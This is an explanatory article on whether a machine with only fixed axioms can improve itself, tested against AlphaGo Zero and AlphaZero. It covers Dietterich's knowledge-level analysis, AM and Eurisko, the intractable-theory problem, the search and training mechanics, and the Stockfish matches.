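# Superhuman game play learned from the rules alone, and the argument that a machine cannot exceed its axioms

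## The argument that a machine cannot exceed its axioms

A reasoning system starts from statements it takes for granted and draws conclusions from them. If it receives nothing from outside, everything it will ever conclude was in some sense contained in those statements. Some people draw a much larger conclusion from this, that a machine cut off from outside information can only work out the consequences of what it already has, so it cannot improve itself beyond that. This argument has no established name, so it is called the axiom-ceiling argument here.

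Board games offer a way to test the argument. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, trained only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. This appears to contradict the argument, but whether it does depends on what "contained in" means.

### Axioms and what follows from them

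An axiom is a statement that a system accepts without proof. A rule of inference lets us derive one statement from others, such as "x is a B" from "every A is a B" and "x is an A". The deductive closure of a set of axioms is the set of all statements that we can derive from them by applying the rules any number of times, whether or not anyone has done so.

*Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) gives a small example. A user types two facts into a database program called MRS: all men are mortal, and Socrates is a man. When the user asks whether Socrates is mortal, the program answers yes, although nobody typed that in, because it belongs to the closure of the two facts, the set of all statements that follow from them. When the user asks whether Homer is mortal, the program has no answer, and more computing time would not help, because neither fact mentions Homer. Once the user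 adds that Homer is a man, the program answers yes. Adding this fact enlarged the closure, whereas deriving "Socrates is mortal" did not.

With these terms the axiom-ceiling argument runs as follows.

1. A closed system has fixed axioms and fixed rules of inference, and it receives nothing from outside once it has started.
2. Everything the system derives lies in the deductive closure of its axioms.
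3. Deriving a statement does not enlarge the closure.
4. To improve beyond its starting point, the system would have to come to know something outside that closure.
5. Therefore a closed system cannot improve beyond its starting point.

The first premise only defines "closed", and the next two follow from the definition of closure, so the argument depends on premise 4. That premise is true only if a system counts as knowing from the outset everything that its axioms imply. A student who has just heard the axioms of geometry does not, in any ordinary sense, know Pythagoras's theorem, and improves by proving it. Dietterich comes close to the first half of the argument when he writes that a deductive system without external inputs has "no source of novelty" and can only compute the consequences of what it implicitly knows. But he qualifies "knows" with "implicitly", and he does not claim that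 such a system cannot get better at anything.

The argument has two versions that need separate answers. The first is about truths. It holds that the machine learns nothing new, because its axioms already implied whatever it comes to believe. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, addressed the closely related claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He thought this claim came from an assumption that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to make, that all the consequences of a fact reach a mind as soon as the fact does. He granted that the assumption is often useful, but said that it is false and that people who forget this go on to suppose that "there is no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

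In the other version of the argument, the starting vocabulary limits the concepts a machine can have, so a system whose axioms mention only pieces and squares can never think about anything else. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe an apparent counterexample. LEX, a program that learned to solve integrals, had a fixed list of terms for describing them. Paul Utgoff wrote an addition to it, STABB, that could extend the list. In one case STABB worked backwards from the conditions under which a solution succeeded and added a term nobody had supplied, the odd integers, defined as the numbers *x* for which (*x* − 1)/2 is an integer.

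A defender of the argument can answer that the new term adds nothing, since anyone can put the definition in place of "odd" and get back a sentence in the old vocabulary. The answer is correct, but it gives away most of what made this version interesting. The limit now falls on what the starting terms can define, and a handful of terms can define a very great deal. (Later variants of the argument measure information instead, through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, or through Gregory Chaitin's theorem on what axioms can prove.)

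### The bootstrap fallacy, AM and Eurisko

Some in artificial intelligence have reached the same conclusion on quite different grounds. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that the idea of a machine improving itself without bound is called the "bootstrap fallacy", a view with a fairly strong following among AI researchers and cognitive scientists. The view rests mostly on decades of experience with learning systems that were supposed to improve themselves but stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepts this as a fair description of many particular programs and asks whether it applies to all possible ones.

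The programs most often cited in this connection are AM and Eurisko, both by Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic because they came closer than any other programs to the kind of learning that everyone wanted. AM, from the mid-1970s, did simple mathematical research. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how the program began with a hundred very incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about which lines of enquiry are likely to be productive. AM used the heuristics to add small tasks to a common priority list, with reasons for doing them. One task might be to look for a generalization of the prime numbers because the primes had turned out to be useful. Within an hour, AM had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and had arrived at theorems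 such as unique factorization (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way).

Then AM stopped making discoveries. Lenat argues in *EURISKO* that this happened because AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened. He tried to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore, which proved much harder than he expected. The difficulty helped explain AM's early success. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, which is so closely related to mathematics that the altered code was often another sensible mathematical concept. When Lenat applied the same alterations to heuristics, they almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. So he designed a new language for Eurisko that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, and small changes began to produce sensible results again.

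Eurisko worked in eight areas, from number theory to three-dimensional computer chips. In 1981 it won a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which entrants design fleets of warships. The journalist George Johnson reported that the program had found its design principles itself, "with some help from its inventor".

In explaining why these programs stalled, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* moved the emphasis from heuristics to the way a program represents its concepts. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, discussed a third explanation, from Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, that the programs lacked the huge stock of common knowledge that people share. Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three. He guessed that AM's operations for making concepts happened to generate a space crowded with interesting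 ones, so that even a brute-force search would have done fairly well. He had a little evidence for this, because Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University had applied a set of such operations blindly and recovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more.

According to Hall, limited search capped the complexity that AM and Eurisko could reach, and genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, hit the "same search-limited ceiling on complexity." Each structure a system builds gives it more to combine, so the space it must search grows as it succeeds. Hall remarks that, by this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it did not, he infers that some technique must keep reducing the search as complexity rises.

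None of this is good evidence for premise 4, because the programs stopped far short of what their starting concepts could express. AM got only a little way into number theory, although the concepts of set theory it started with are enough to define nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

Hall disagrees with the dictum he reports and concludes that unbounded self-improvement is possible. He acknowledges that every learner needs a built-in preference for some patterns over others (an inductive bias), which narrows what it can learn, and that there is a clear limit to the concepts animals can form. His favourite evidence for unbounded improvement is the scientific community, whose learning has no upper limit that he can see. This evidence has some force against the bootstrap dictum but much less against the axiom-ceiling argument, because scientists run experiments and so are not a closed system.

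### What a program already knows

Dietterich's 1986 paper gives an unusually exact account of what would make premise 4 true, although his aim was to classify learning programs. He started from the "knowledge level" of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, which describes a system only by its goals and knowledge, ignoring the machinery inside. To predict what the system will do, one assumes that it chooses actions it knows will serve its goals. For example, a monkey that wants bananas, and knows what pushing a chair, climbing and grasping each achieve, should push the chair under the bananas and climb up.

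That prediction also assumes that the monkey puts the separate facts together. Dietterich stated this assumption as an axiom of knowledge closure, under which an agent that knows a body of facts also knows all their deductive consequences.

He then applied it to chess. An ideal player knows the starting position and the legal moves. By the axiom, the player also knows which moves win from every position and the outcome of every possible game, and so plays perfectly. "Few computations are as infeasible!" Dietterich added. Ordinary people and programs that have just been given the rules play miserably.

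LEX shows how the axiom affects what counts as learning. The program began with the standard operations of integration, such as integration by parts and moving a constant outside the integral. It searched breadth-first, trying all the short sequences of operations before any longer ones. With enough time and memory, this search would solve every integral that the operations can solve. After each success, LEX reviewed its search, noted where an operation had led to the solution and where it had not, and generalized these cases into heuristics about when to try each operation. The heuristics made LEX faster, but it could have solved the same integrals from the start, given long enough, so at the knowledge level it had not changed. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, in which performance improves without any change in what the system knows.

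Other programs do gain knowledge, and some gain it without justification. Suppose AQ11, a program that extracts rules from examples, is given three objects: a small red square that is pretty, a big black circle that is pretty, and a small black circle that is not. It concludes that all big or red things are pretty. The examples don't entail this rule, because "all big or square things are pretty" fits them equally well, and so does a list of the two pretty objects. AQ11 reaches its rule because its designers built in a preference for general rules with few alternatives. Dietterich calls such steps unjustified inductive leaps. Their results lie outside the deductive closure of the examples and may be wrong.

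So premises 1 to 3 do not cover every machine. Dietterich imagined a program that generates random sentences and believes any that do not contradict what it already believes. Its beliefs grow even though it takes in no training examples. He thought AM was similar, because it made concepts by guided mutation, received nothing from outside, and knew more when it finished than when it began. The example does little to support self-improvement, since believing random sentences does not make a program more reliable. But it does show that the claim about novelty needs the word "deductive".

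Dietterich's later rewriting of the paper, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, closed this gap by changing the definition of knowledge. Under the new definition, a system knows whatever its behaviour would reveal if it had infinite computing resources before it acted. A deterministic system without inputs can then never gain knowledge, because unlimited computation would have produced the same results at the start. (A true source of randomness counts as an input.) This is almost word for word the conclusion of the axiom-ceiling argument, and it is correct because the definition credits the system from the start with results that a real machine has to compute.

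On Dietterich's analysis, a chess grandmaster's years of study produce only symbol-level learning, a result he calls "very unsatisfying". To address this, he divided the grandmaster into two parts. One part knows the rules and could in principle search every continuation to the end. The other is a store of patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and it starts out empty. Taken alone, the second part clearly gains knowledge. Whether a system has learned something new therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. In the later text, Dietterich suspects that if the boundary includes the whole universe, all learning becomes symbol-level learning.

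### The intractable theory problem

Mitchell and colleagues met the same difficulty in practical work. Their method, explanation-based generalization, lets a program learn from a single example when it already has a theory of the subject. The program proves from the theory that the example belongs to some class, then works back through the proof to find the general conditions under which it would still hold. Steven Minton's program for Go-Moku, a game in which five in a row wins, learned a tactic in roughly this way. It took one winning sequence of moves and worked back from the five in a row to a general description of a position from which the win is forced: three stones in a row with one empty space on one side and two on the other. That this position wins follows from the rules of Go-Moku but isn't written in them.

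Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that such a program has not learned anything. They concede that their method yields no truly new knowledge and only reworks what the learner already knows implicitly, but they call this statement "somewhat misleading". Their example is chess. Someone who has heard the rules knows in principle everything there is to know about the game, and the optimal strategy follows from the rules by deduction, but learning that strategy is still far from trivial.

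They called the obstacle the intractable theory problem. The rules of chess are a complete theory, sufficient to explain why any move is good or bad. But nobody would use them to explain why advancing the king's pawn two squares on the first move leads to at least a draw for White. The proof would have to cover every reply, every answer to every reply, and so on to the end of the game, and that computation is infeasible for nearly every move in chess. People cope by building cruder but usable theories, such as "a king with many friendly pieces around it is safe." This rule is sometimes false and is not among the axioms, but a player who believes it will beat one who knows only how the pieces move.

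Mitchell and colleagues distinguish an intractable theory from an incomplete one. Reasoning from existing economics, for example, cannot prove why a particular share doubled in price over a year, because the theory leaves out too much. The axiom-ceiling argument lacks this distinction. When the theory is incomplete, the learner needs facts from outside, just as MRS had to be told about Homer. When it is intractable, the answer already follows from the axioms, and the learner needs computation or a good shortcut to find it.

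### Perfect play

A two-player game with no dice and no hidden cards is a good subject for finding out which of these limits a learner has hit, because its theory is certainly complete. The rules settle every relevant fact about the game, including the result that the two players can force from each position.

The reasoning starts from the end of the game. The rules determine who has won a finished game, so each final position *p* can be given a value *v*(*p*) of +1 if White has won, −1 if Black has won, and 0 for a draw. If every legal move from a position *p* ends the game, White will choose the move with the highest value and Black the lowest, so *v*(*p*) is the maximum of *v* over the positions that can be reached from *p* if White is to move, and the minimum if Black is to move. The same rule then gives values to the positions two steps from the end, and so on back to the opening.

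Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose to lose or win, and after the second, to lose or draw. Black will answer the first move by winning and the second by drawing, so the moves are worth −1 and 0 to White, and the position is a draw. This calculation involves no judgment of style or difficulty. Perfect play is play that never worsens the value of the position for the player who moves.

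The idea goes back to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates and discusses it. Zermelo showed that one can define the value of a chess position objectively, without appeal to notions such as "the perfect player". He worked with sets of possible continuations, not with backward induction as many textbooks claim. He also allowed games to go on forever and counted endless games as draws. László Kalmár gave the modern statement in 1928–29: every position is either a forced win for one of the players or a position in which both can avoid losing.

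Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win can take. He argued that one never needs more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reached the same position twice could have won sooner by playing the first time as he did the second. Dénes König noticed that this assumes the opponent would also have played the same way the first time, and Kalmár repaired the proof. The bound is of no practical help in chess. Zermelo left the value of the starting position open and remarked that chess would lose "the character of a game" if the exact answer were known.

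This makes such games a clean test. In chess or Go, the theory is complete and sets a definite ceiling, which is perfect play. With dice, the rules would fix only an average result, and with hidden cards, a player would have to reason about what the opponent holds. The program can start with only the theory, and its strength is easy to measure against players who learned in some other way.

### What each side predicts

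Read strictly, the axiom-ceiling argument implies only that a program that starts with just the rules will never do better than perfect play. Nobody disputes this, and no match result could refute it. But it doesn't settle whether such a program can beat the best humans, because it leaves open how far below perfect play they are.

On the stronger reading of the argument, a closed system can only rearrange what it started with. A program that starts with only the moves of the pieces would therefore gain nothing new from playing against itself, and should improve for a while and stall early, as AM did. It should stay below people who can draw on the openings, strategic principles and sense of a good position developed over centuries of human play, and it would need records of human games to catch up. The version about concepts also implies that the trained program should contain nothing that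 corresponds to an idea like king safety, since the rules have no word for it.

Those who think the limit is the amount of computation that search requires, as Turing's reply and the intractable theory problem both suggest, expect a program to be able to improve by playing against itself. In each game it works out a few consequences of the rules that nobody had worked out before. If it can compress these into judgments that hold for positions it has not yet seen, it should keep getting stronger with no outside help, and there is no reason for it to slow down at the human level in particular. Concepts such as king safety should turn up inside it if they make good shortcuts. In Dietterich's terms, the part of the program that judges positions would gain a great deal of knowledge, although the program as a whole would gain none.

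This side must also accept the less comfortable prediction that improvement will stop, possibly well short of perfect play, wherever the next useful consequence of the rules takes too much computation to find or the learner has no good way to represent it. The length of the rules should make little difference to where this happens, so a program could master Go from its rules alone and still fail at a game whose rules fit in one sentence.

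## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: from random play to superhuman play

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. But AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and only then improved by playing against itself. It was therefore a poor test of the argument that a machine cannot exceed its axioms, because a defender of the argument could attribute the win to the human games.

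*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, went from random moves to beating every earlier version of AlphaGo. AlphaZero followed in December and used almost the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. Both programs combine a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead, and train the network to match the search's results.

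### The board and the network

The network takes in a position as a stack of grids, each the size of the board. For Go there are 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. One has a 1 wherever the current player has a stone and a 0 everywhere else, another does the same for the opponent, and 14 more do this for the seven previous positions. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The input includes earlier positions because Go forbids repetitions, so you can't tell from the current stones alone which moves are legal. It includes the colour because White receives extra points (7.5 in DeepMind's test matches) for moving second.

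*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used 119 grids for chess, more than for Go. They include grids for each type of piece on each side, repetitions, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. All of this information comes from the rules, and no grid shows whether a king is safe or a pawn is weak.

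From these grids the network computes two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*; *θ*)

Here *s* is the position and *θ* is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy **p** gives every possible move a probability. In Go it has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. In chess it has 4,672, because each of the 64 squares can be the start of 73 kinds of move. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value *v*, a number between −1 and 1, estimates the result for the player to move, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

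The network has many convolutional layers between its input and its outputs. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors to every 3-by-3 patch of the board, so what it learns about a shape in one corner carries over to the others. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 20 blocks, most of which had two such layers of 256 detectors each. Before training, all the parameters are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

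### The search

Traditional chess programs approximate the backward calculation that defines perfect play. They look some moves ahead, score the positions they reach with a hand-made formula, and pass the scores back as maximums and minimums. (Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot change the result.) In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that generations of researchers grew up with this method and made sure the search tried every move, since a harmless-looking move can hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, worked much better in Go, even though it samples lines of play and deliberately leaves moves out.

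AlphaGo Zero's version stores four numbers for each move *a* that it considers in a position *s*:

- *N*(*s*, *a*), how often the search has tried the move;
- *W*(*s*, *a*), the sum of the values found after it;
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *W*/*N*, their average;
- *P*(*s*, *a*), the probability that the network's policy gave the move before any search.

The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where

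*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

and *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has tried any move from *s*. *Q* is what the search has learned about the move so far. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks when the search tries the move and grows slowly when it tries others. So the early simulations mostly follow the network's suggestions, and the later ones follow the averages.

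The value of *c* sets how much the search explores. In AlphaZero it rises slightly as visits accumulate, from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) gives the formula as log((1 + *N*(*s*) + 19,652)/19,652) + 1.25 and notes that the AlphaZero paper offers no experiments to support these numbers.

A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree. The program runs the network on this position and stores the policy as the *P* values of the new moves. It then passes the value back along the path, adding it to *W* and adding 1 to *N* for each move. The value changes sign at every step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If the game is over in the new position, the program uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

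Averaging can stand in for taking the maximum and minimum because the search spends most of its visits on the strongest replies it has found, which pulls the average towards the result of good play. Silver and colleagues suggest in the AlphaZero preprint that averaging also suits neural networks, whose estimates contain odd errors. Averaging over a large tree tends to cancel these errors out, whereas a search by maximum and minimum can carry the biggest one to the top of the tree.

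### A worked update

Suppose the player to move has three legal moves, and the search has made nine visits to them so far. With *c* = 1.25 and √9 = 3, the numbers might look like this:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *W* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.32 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.08 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.150 | −0.150 |

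The network gives A a higher probability, but B has done better in the search, and B's total is now slightly higher. So the next simulation plays B and continues to a new position, which the network values at 0.6 from this player's point of view. The program adds that value to B's record, so *N* becomes 4, *W* becomes 1.2 and *Q* rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The simulation after that would also play B. If the network had valued the new position at −0.6 instead, B's average would have fallen to 0 and the search would have gone back to A.

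If the search stopped here, the visit counts would be 5, 4 and 1. A is still ahead because ten visits are too few for the counts to reflect the averages. In a real game, AlphaZero runs many more simulations and then plays the most visited move.

### What the network learns from

During training, the program plays both sides of every game and runs a search before each move. It saves each position with two targets. The target for the policy is the share of visits that each move received, written **π**. In the example, **π** is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the network's output was (0.60, 0.32, 0.08), so training should slightly raise the probability the network gives to B. Visit counts are a steadier target than averages because one or two lucky estimates can give a move a high average, but a move gets many visits only if it continues to score well.

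The target for the value is the final result of the game, *z*, which is 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw.) Training then changes the parameters to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the player won, this term is 0.9², or 0.81. The sum over moves is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares. In the example the sum is about 0.96, and it would fall to 0.94 if the policy matched the shares exactly. The last term, with a small constant *k*, penalizes large parameters to keep the network from memorizing its training games.

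### Why the loop improves

The network evaluates a position in a single pass, while the search plays out hundreds of continuations, applying the rules exactly at each step and running the network on the resulting positions. The search therefore usually finds much better moves than the network's own first choice; the finished AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points when it played without search. Training then teaches the network to produce in one pass something close to what the search needed hundreds of passes to find. The next search starts with better suggestions and estimates, so the same number of simulations produces stronger moves for the network to imitate.

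Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well a way of playing does and using the estimates to improve it. Both steps are approximate here, because the network cannot fit every target and the search covers only a tiny part of the tree, so a round may not improve play. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless progressed smoothly, although earlier work had suggested that self-play might cycle without improving or that the network might forget what it had learned earlier.

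The network needs to learn from the results of the games as well as from the search. The search relies on the network's value estimates, so if those were wrong, the network could keep learning from a search distorted by its own errors. The rules alone determine who has won, so the results don't depend on those estimates.

At the beginning of training, the moves are random and the values are noise, but every game still ends with a winner. The network can first learn to evaluate positions near the end, where even random play has little chance of changing the result. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then reach those positions and choose moves that lead to the good ones. This improves play at that stage, which makes the results a better guide to the positions before it. Information about winning and losing thus spreads backwards through the game, much as it does in the calculation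 of perfect play. But the program learns only about positions like those in its own games, and its values describe the result of play at its current level, which may be far from perfect.

A Go game of 200 moves yields one result, and the program attaches it to all 200 positions, including those in which the eventual loser was well ahead. The program therefore learns little from a single game and needs millions of them. Self-play supplies these games without outside data and always provides an opponent of about the right strength.

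Training must also encourage exploration, since a program that plays only the moves it currently rates highest may never learn that they are bad. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move might be tried. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it also chose moves at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search had visited them.

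### AlphaGo Zero's results

In DeepMind's first full run, which lasted about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) for each move. After every round of training, the new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far before it could replace it in generating self-play games.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours its play took some account of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. It also found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, chasing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

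AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee had 48.

A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version of AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same kind of network, search and self-play, but it had started from human games and also used hand-made features of the position. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning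 about 75% of games.

So a program caught up without human games, contrary to the stronger reading of the axiom-ceiling argument. Silver and colleagues also tested this more directly by training an identical network to predict human moves. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. In a collection of professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, yet AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who won those games. This is a somewhat weak test of human knowledge, because the human-trained network had learned from amateurs. Master is a tougher comparison, but it also used hand-made features, so it is hard to say how much the human games helped or hurt it.

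### AlphaZero and the first match with Stockfish

AlphaZero removed several features that were specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training positions from each one. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use it in chess, shogi or Go. AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi allow draws. It also updated one network continuously, without matches between old and new versions.

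DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, using 800 simulations per move. AlphaZero played chess against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship; shogi against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2018 with new matches and some different training figures.

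| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| 100-game match (2017) | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost | 60 won, 40 lost |
| Main match (2018) | 155 won, 839 drawn, 6 lost | 91.2% won | 61% won |

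In quick test games, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish after four hours of training and ahead of Elmo after two. But training used 5,000 TPUs just to generate games, and a single chip would have needed about five years to do what they did in nine hours for chess.

The 2017 chess result drew immediate objections. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected reactions from leading grandmasters and printed a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the settings. Each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how it chooses when to spend longer on a move. The version of Stockfish was a year old. It ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table, the memory that stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small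 for that many searches. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

Others complained that the hardware was unequal. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like a laptop. Romstad thought that comparing two such different programs was like comparing "apples to orangutans", though he also said that both played at a superhuman level. As the news site chess24 later summed it up, critics suspected that Stockfish might still have won in fair conditions.

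### The second match

The 1,000-game match in the 2018 paper addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide the time freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. According to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, Stockfish also had a 32-gigabyte hash table, up from one gigabyte in the first match, and endgame tablebases, which list the perfect moves for positions with few pieces left. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

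DeepMind also matched AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, identifies the newer version as Stockfish 9. AlphaZero won these matches too, although Stockfish with the book won a substantial number of games as White. AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete reports that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when Stockfish had 30 times as much thinking time.

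Romstad was partly right. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's score, counting draws as half, fell from 64% to just over 57%, roughly as expected if the settings had hurt Stockfish, although AlphaZero had also changed between the matches. But the settings don't explain why AlphaZero won, since it won both matches.

The complaint about hardware is harder to settle. AlphaZero played on one machine with as many processor cores as Stockfish had, plus four TPUs. Silver and colleagues estimate that each TPU was about as fast as a high-end graphics card that anyone could buy. Stockfish could not have used such chips. It examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. Because the programs work so differently, there is no obvious way to give them equal resources, and the match does not show which would be stronger for the same money.

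The exact margin matters little to the axiom-ceiling argument, because Stockfish was already far better than any human. Computers had beaten the human world champion in 1997 and had kept improving, with evaluation rules that strong players and programmers refined over decades. AlphaZero's papers report no matches against people, so its superhuman strength is inferred from its results against programs like Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero's is likewise inferred from its wins over two programs that had beaten top professionals. These results are strong evidence of overall strength, but weaker evidence of how each program would cope with an opponent who was looking for its particular mistakes.

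### What DeepMind supplied besides the rules

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero started "*tabula rasa*", with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules, but they also listed the knowledge it did use. The program received the rules as a perfect simulator that could produce the position after any move and score any finished game. The designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and, in Go, built in the game's symmetries. For scoring, they chose a version of the rules that gives a definite result even when the players have not finished marking out their territory.

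DeepMind's engineers also supplied the method. They built in Monte Carlo tree search, convolutional layers and the idea of learning from visit counts, and they knew from earlier research that the search worked well in Go.

DeepMind also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings, using an automatic procedure to choose those that gave the best results with a network from a preliminary run. It repeated this before the 40-day run. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games. *Alphazero news*, a computer-chess forum thread, reproduces the list of settings that DeepMind published with the 2018 paper, including a limit of 512 moves for a game of chess or shogi and 722 for Go. DeepMind scaled the amount of random noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

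Computing power is the remaining item, and probably the hardest to do without. Two older programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, played by the same rules of Go as AlphaGo Zero and also learned by self-play, but they got no further than weak amateur level.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, thought this amounted to a great deal of innate machinery. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treats the abilities of any mind or machine as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge and almost no built-in algorithms. Marcus argues that AlphaGo Zero and its relatives have all three. The tree search, convolutional layers, board layout and rules were built in, not learned from experience.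 Even the decision to use symmetries in Go and drop them for chess came from human knowledge of the two games.

Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. Its only inputs were the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules, no special representation of each game and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its extra structure. On this view, AlphaGo Zero demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", the opposite of what DeepMind said it showed.

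Marcus did not test the Atari system on Go, but DeepMind's experiments support the general point. Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the older convolutional network with the newer design added over 600 Elo points, and using one network for both policy and value added about 600 more. The rules were also the same, so the whole difference in strength came from the design of the learner.

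The best reply is that this structure contained no advice about how to play. Silver and colleagues supported this in the 2018 paper by using the same network architecture, algorithm and settings for three games, apart from the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry trick that Marcus had pointed to, and it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that did. Convolution suits Go, where a shape works in much the same way anywhere on the board, but it fits chess less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its rank. Stockfish's formula for judging positions, by contrast, has hand-made terms for the worth of each piece, king safety, pawn structure and much else. AlphaZero had none of these terms and had to learn whatever it needed in their place.

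The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Marcus is right that the rules of chess would not have produced a strong player without a suitable learner, and that people chose that learner. But tree search and convolution reduce the computation needed to find out whether to give up a knight for an attack; they do not contain the answer. The designers also could not have put superhuman judgment into the program by hand, because they did not have it. Even Fan Hui, a designer who had been European Go champion, lost to the first version of AlphaGo in 2015.

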